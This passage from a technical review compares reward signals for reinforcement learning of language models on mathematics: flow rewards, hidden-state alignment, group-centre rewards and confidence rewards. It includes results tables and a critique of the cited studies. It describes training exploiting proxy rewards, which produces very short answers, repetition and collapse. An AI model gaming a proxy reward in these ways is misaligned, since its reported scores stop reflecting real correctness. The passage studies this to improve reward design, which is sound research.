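$$A_k = A_{\text{verifier}} - \beta \sum_{s \ge k} \hat d_s\,\mathbf 1\bigl[|\hat d_s| > \eta\bigr], \qquad \beta = 0.01.$$

The sum runs to the end of the attempt, so a hundred tokens with $\hat d = -1$ would add 1 to the advantage of the first of them, about as much as the verifier contributes. Because the scores are rescaled within each attempt, the reward depends mostly on how a token compares with others in the same attempt. An attempt made up entirely of unusual states still gets scores from −1 to 1.

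The flow network first learned from 93,000 mathematical problems with expert solutions, then kept learning from the policy's own correct attempts. The table gives average first-try accuracy, in per cent, over five sets of mathematics problems for the text models and six sets of problems with images for the "VL" models. The entropy method also adds to the verifier's reward, favouring tokens where the model's output was uncertain.

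| Model | Verifier alone | With entropy reward | With flow reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.2 | not tested | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 42.8 | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | not tested | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 42.5 | not tested | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.7 | 47.1 | 49.7 |

The flow reward beats the verifier alone for every model, but usually by less than two points, and two of the five mathematics sets have only 30 problems each. The entropy reward is also a weak baseline, since it does worse than no extra reward.

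The expert solutions may account for much of the gain. Neither rival method used them. When Zhang and colleagues left them out for the 3B model, its average on mathematics with images fell from 49.2% to 45.6%. With the verifier alone, the average was 46.8%. A fairer comparison would use the same expert solutions to build a reward from output probabilities.

### Similarity among attempts

Hidden-Align uses hidden states only after the verifier has accepted an attempt. It is an extra term in the training loss and not strictly a reward, though it has a similar purpose. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, take the last layer's hidden state at the token just before the model writes its boxed answer. Correct attempts at the same question already have similar states there, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.84. The extra term makes them more similar:

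$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i, h_j)\Bigr), \qquad \lambda = 0.001,$$

where $P$ contains every pair of correct attempts in the group. A wrong attempt can't benefit from resembling the others, because the verifier has excluded it. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without this term, average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems rose by 3.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 6.2 for the 4B model and 5.4 for the 14B model.

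Aligning the logits instead of the hidden states gave almost no improvement. The 4B model averaged 41.7% across four contests without alignment, 42.6% with aligned logits and 49.7% with aligned hidden states. The logits may still contain the information, since they are a linear function of the normalised last state. Aligning them may have helped less because cosine similarity can differ greatly between the two, and because the logit version used the weight $\lambda$ that worked best for hidden states.

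The gain is also sensitive to the settings. On the same contests, halving $\lambda$ gave 43.8%, multiplying it by five gave 40.4%, and moving from layer 36 to layer 32 gave 44.2%. A large gain at just one setting could be partly luck, but the same setting also helped the smaller and larger models, so luck is less likely to explain the whole effect.

*Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses no verifier and rewards each attempt for having a final hidden state close to the centre of its group. The method finds the centre by averaging the states and then repeatedly giving less weight to distant ones. Qwen3 4B trained this way reached 82.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 79.9% when trained with an answer checker and 72.1% with GPT-4o as judge.

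The idea depends on correct attempts forming the main cluster. In the paper's main illustration, 913 attempts were correct and 34 incorrect, so the centre had to lie among the correct ones. On a question where most attempts give the same wrong answer, the reward would probably favour that answer. Some of the comparisons also look unreliable. With the answer checker, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on MATH, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 55.6%.

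### Rewards from output confidence

Output probabilities can supply a reward without labels, a verifier or hidden states. One such reward, *self-certainty*, averages over an answer's $n$ tokens how far the next-token distribution $p_i$ is from uniform. With $m$ tokens in the vocabulary,

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(-\log m - \frac{1}{m}\sum_v \log p_i(v)\Bigr).$$

This is DeepConf's confidence measure applied to the whole vocabulary, apart from the constant $-\log m$. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards only low entropy and reports better reasoning without any labels.

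Rewards like these can work because confidence and correctness often go together, but like a probe, they become unreliable if confidence stops tracking correctness. In an experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), maximising self-certainty directly first raised accuracy and then made the model collapse. Training was stable when self-certainty was used to compare attempts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

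Results from longer training suggest that the second approach mostly delays the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five label-free rewards on Qwen3 1.7B. Four used output confidence, and one rewarded agreement with the majority answer. Training with the majority reward at first worked as well as training with the true answers. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable settings for the majority reward failed after about 1,000 steps.

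Training failed in different ways depending on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority agreement as rewards.

He and colleagues explain the general pattern as a sharpening of what the model already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set how strongly training keeps the model near its previous version. If training fully optimised the majority reward in each round, the new probability would be

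$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 80% and then 92%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward changed its preferred answer between right and wrong on only three, and strengthened the original preference on the other 22. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the value of certainty rewards likewise depends on how confidence relates to correctness.

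The Stanford probe failed faster than most of these rewards, despite its AUROC of 0.98. In run B, accuracy had already fallen by step 20, whereas it rose at first with the majority reward. The experiments used different tasks and models, so we can't use them to rank the two kinds of reward, but they show that a high AUROC before training is poor evidence that a score will work as a reward.

A probe reward could in principle work better than a confidence reward on questions where the model is confidently wrong, because a confidence reward strengthens those answers, while a probe can learn from labelled examples to give them low scores. Testing this would require training separate copies of the same model with each reward, and another copy with a reward from a classifier trained on output probabilities with the probe's labels, then tracking each copy's verified accuracy on those questions.
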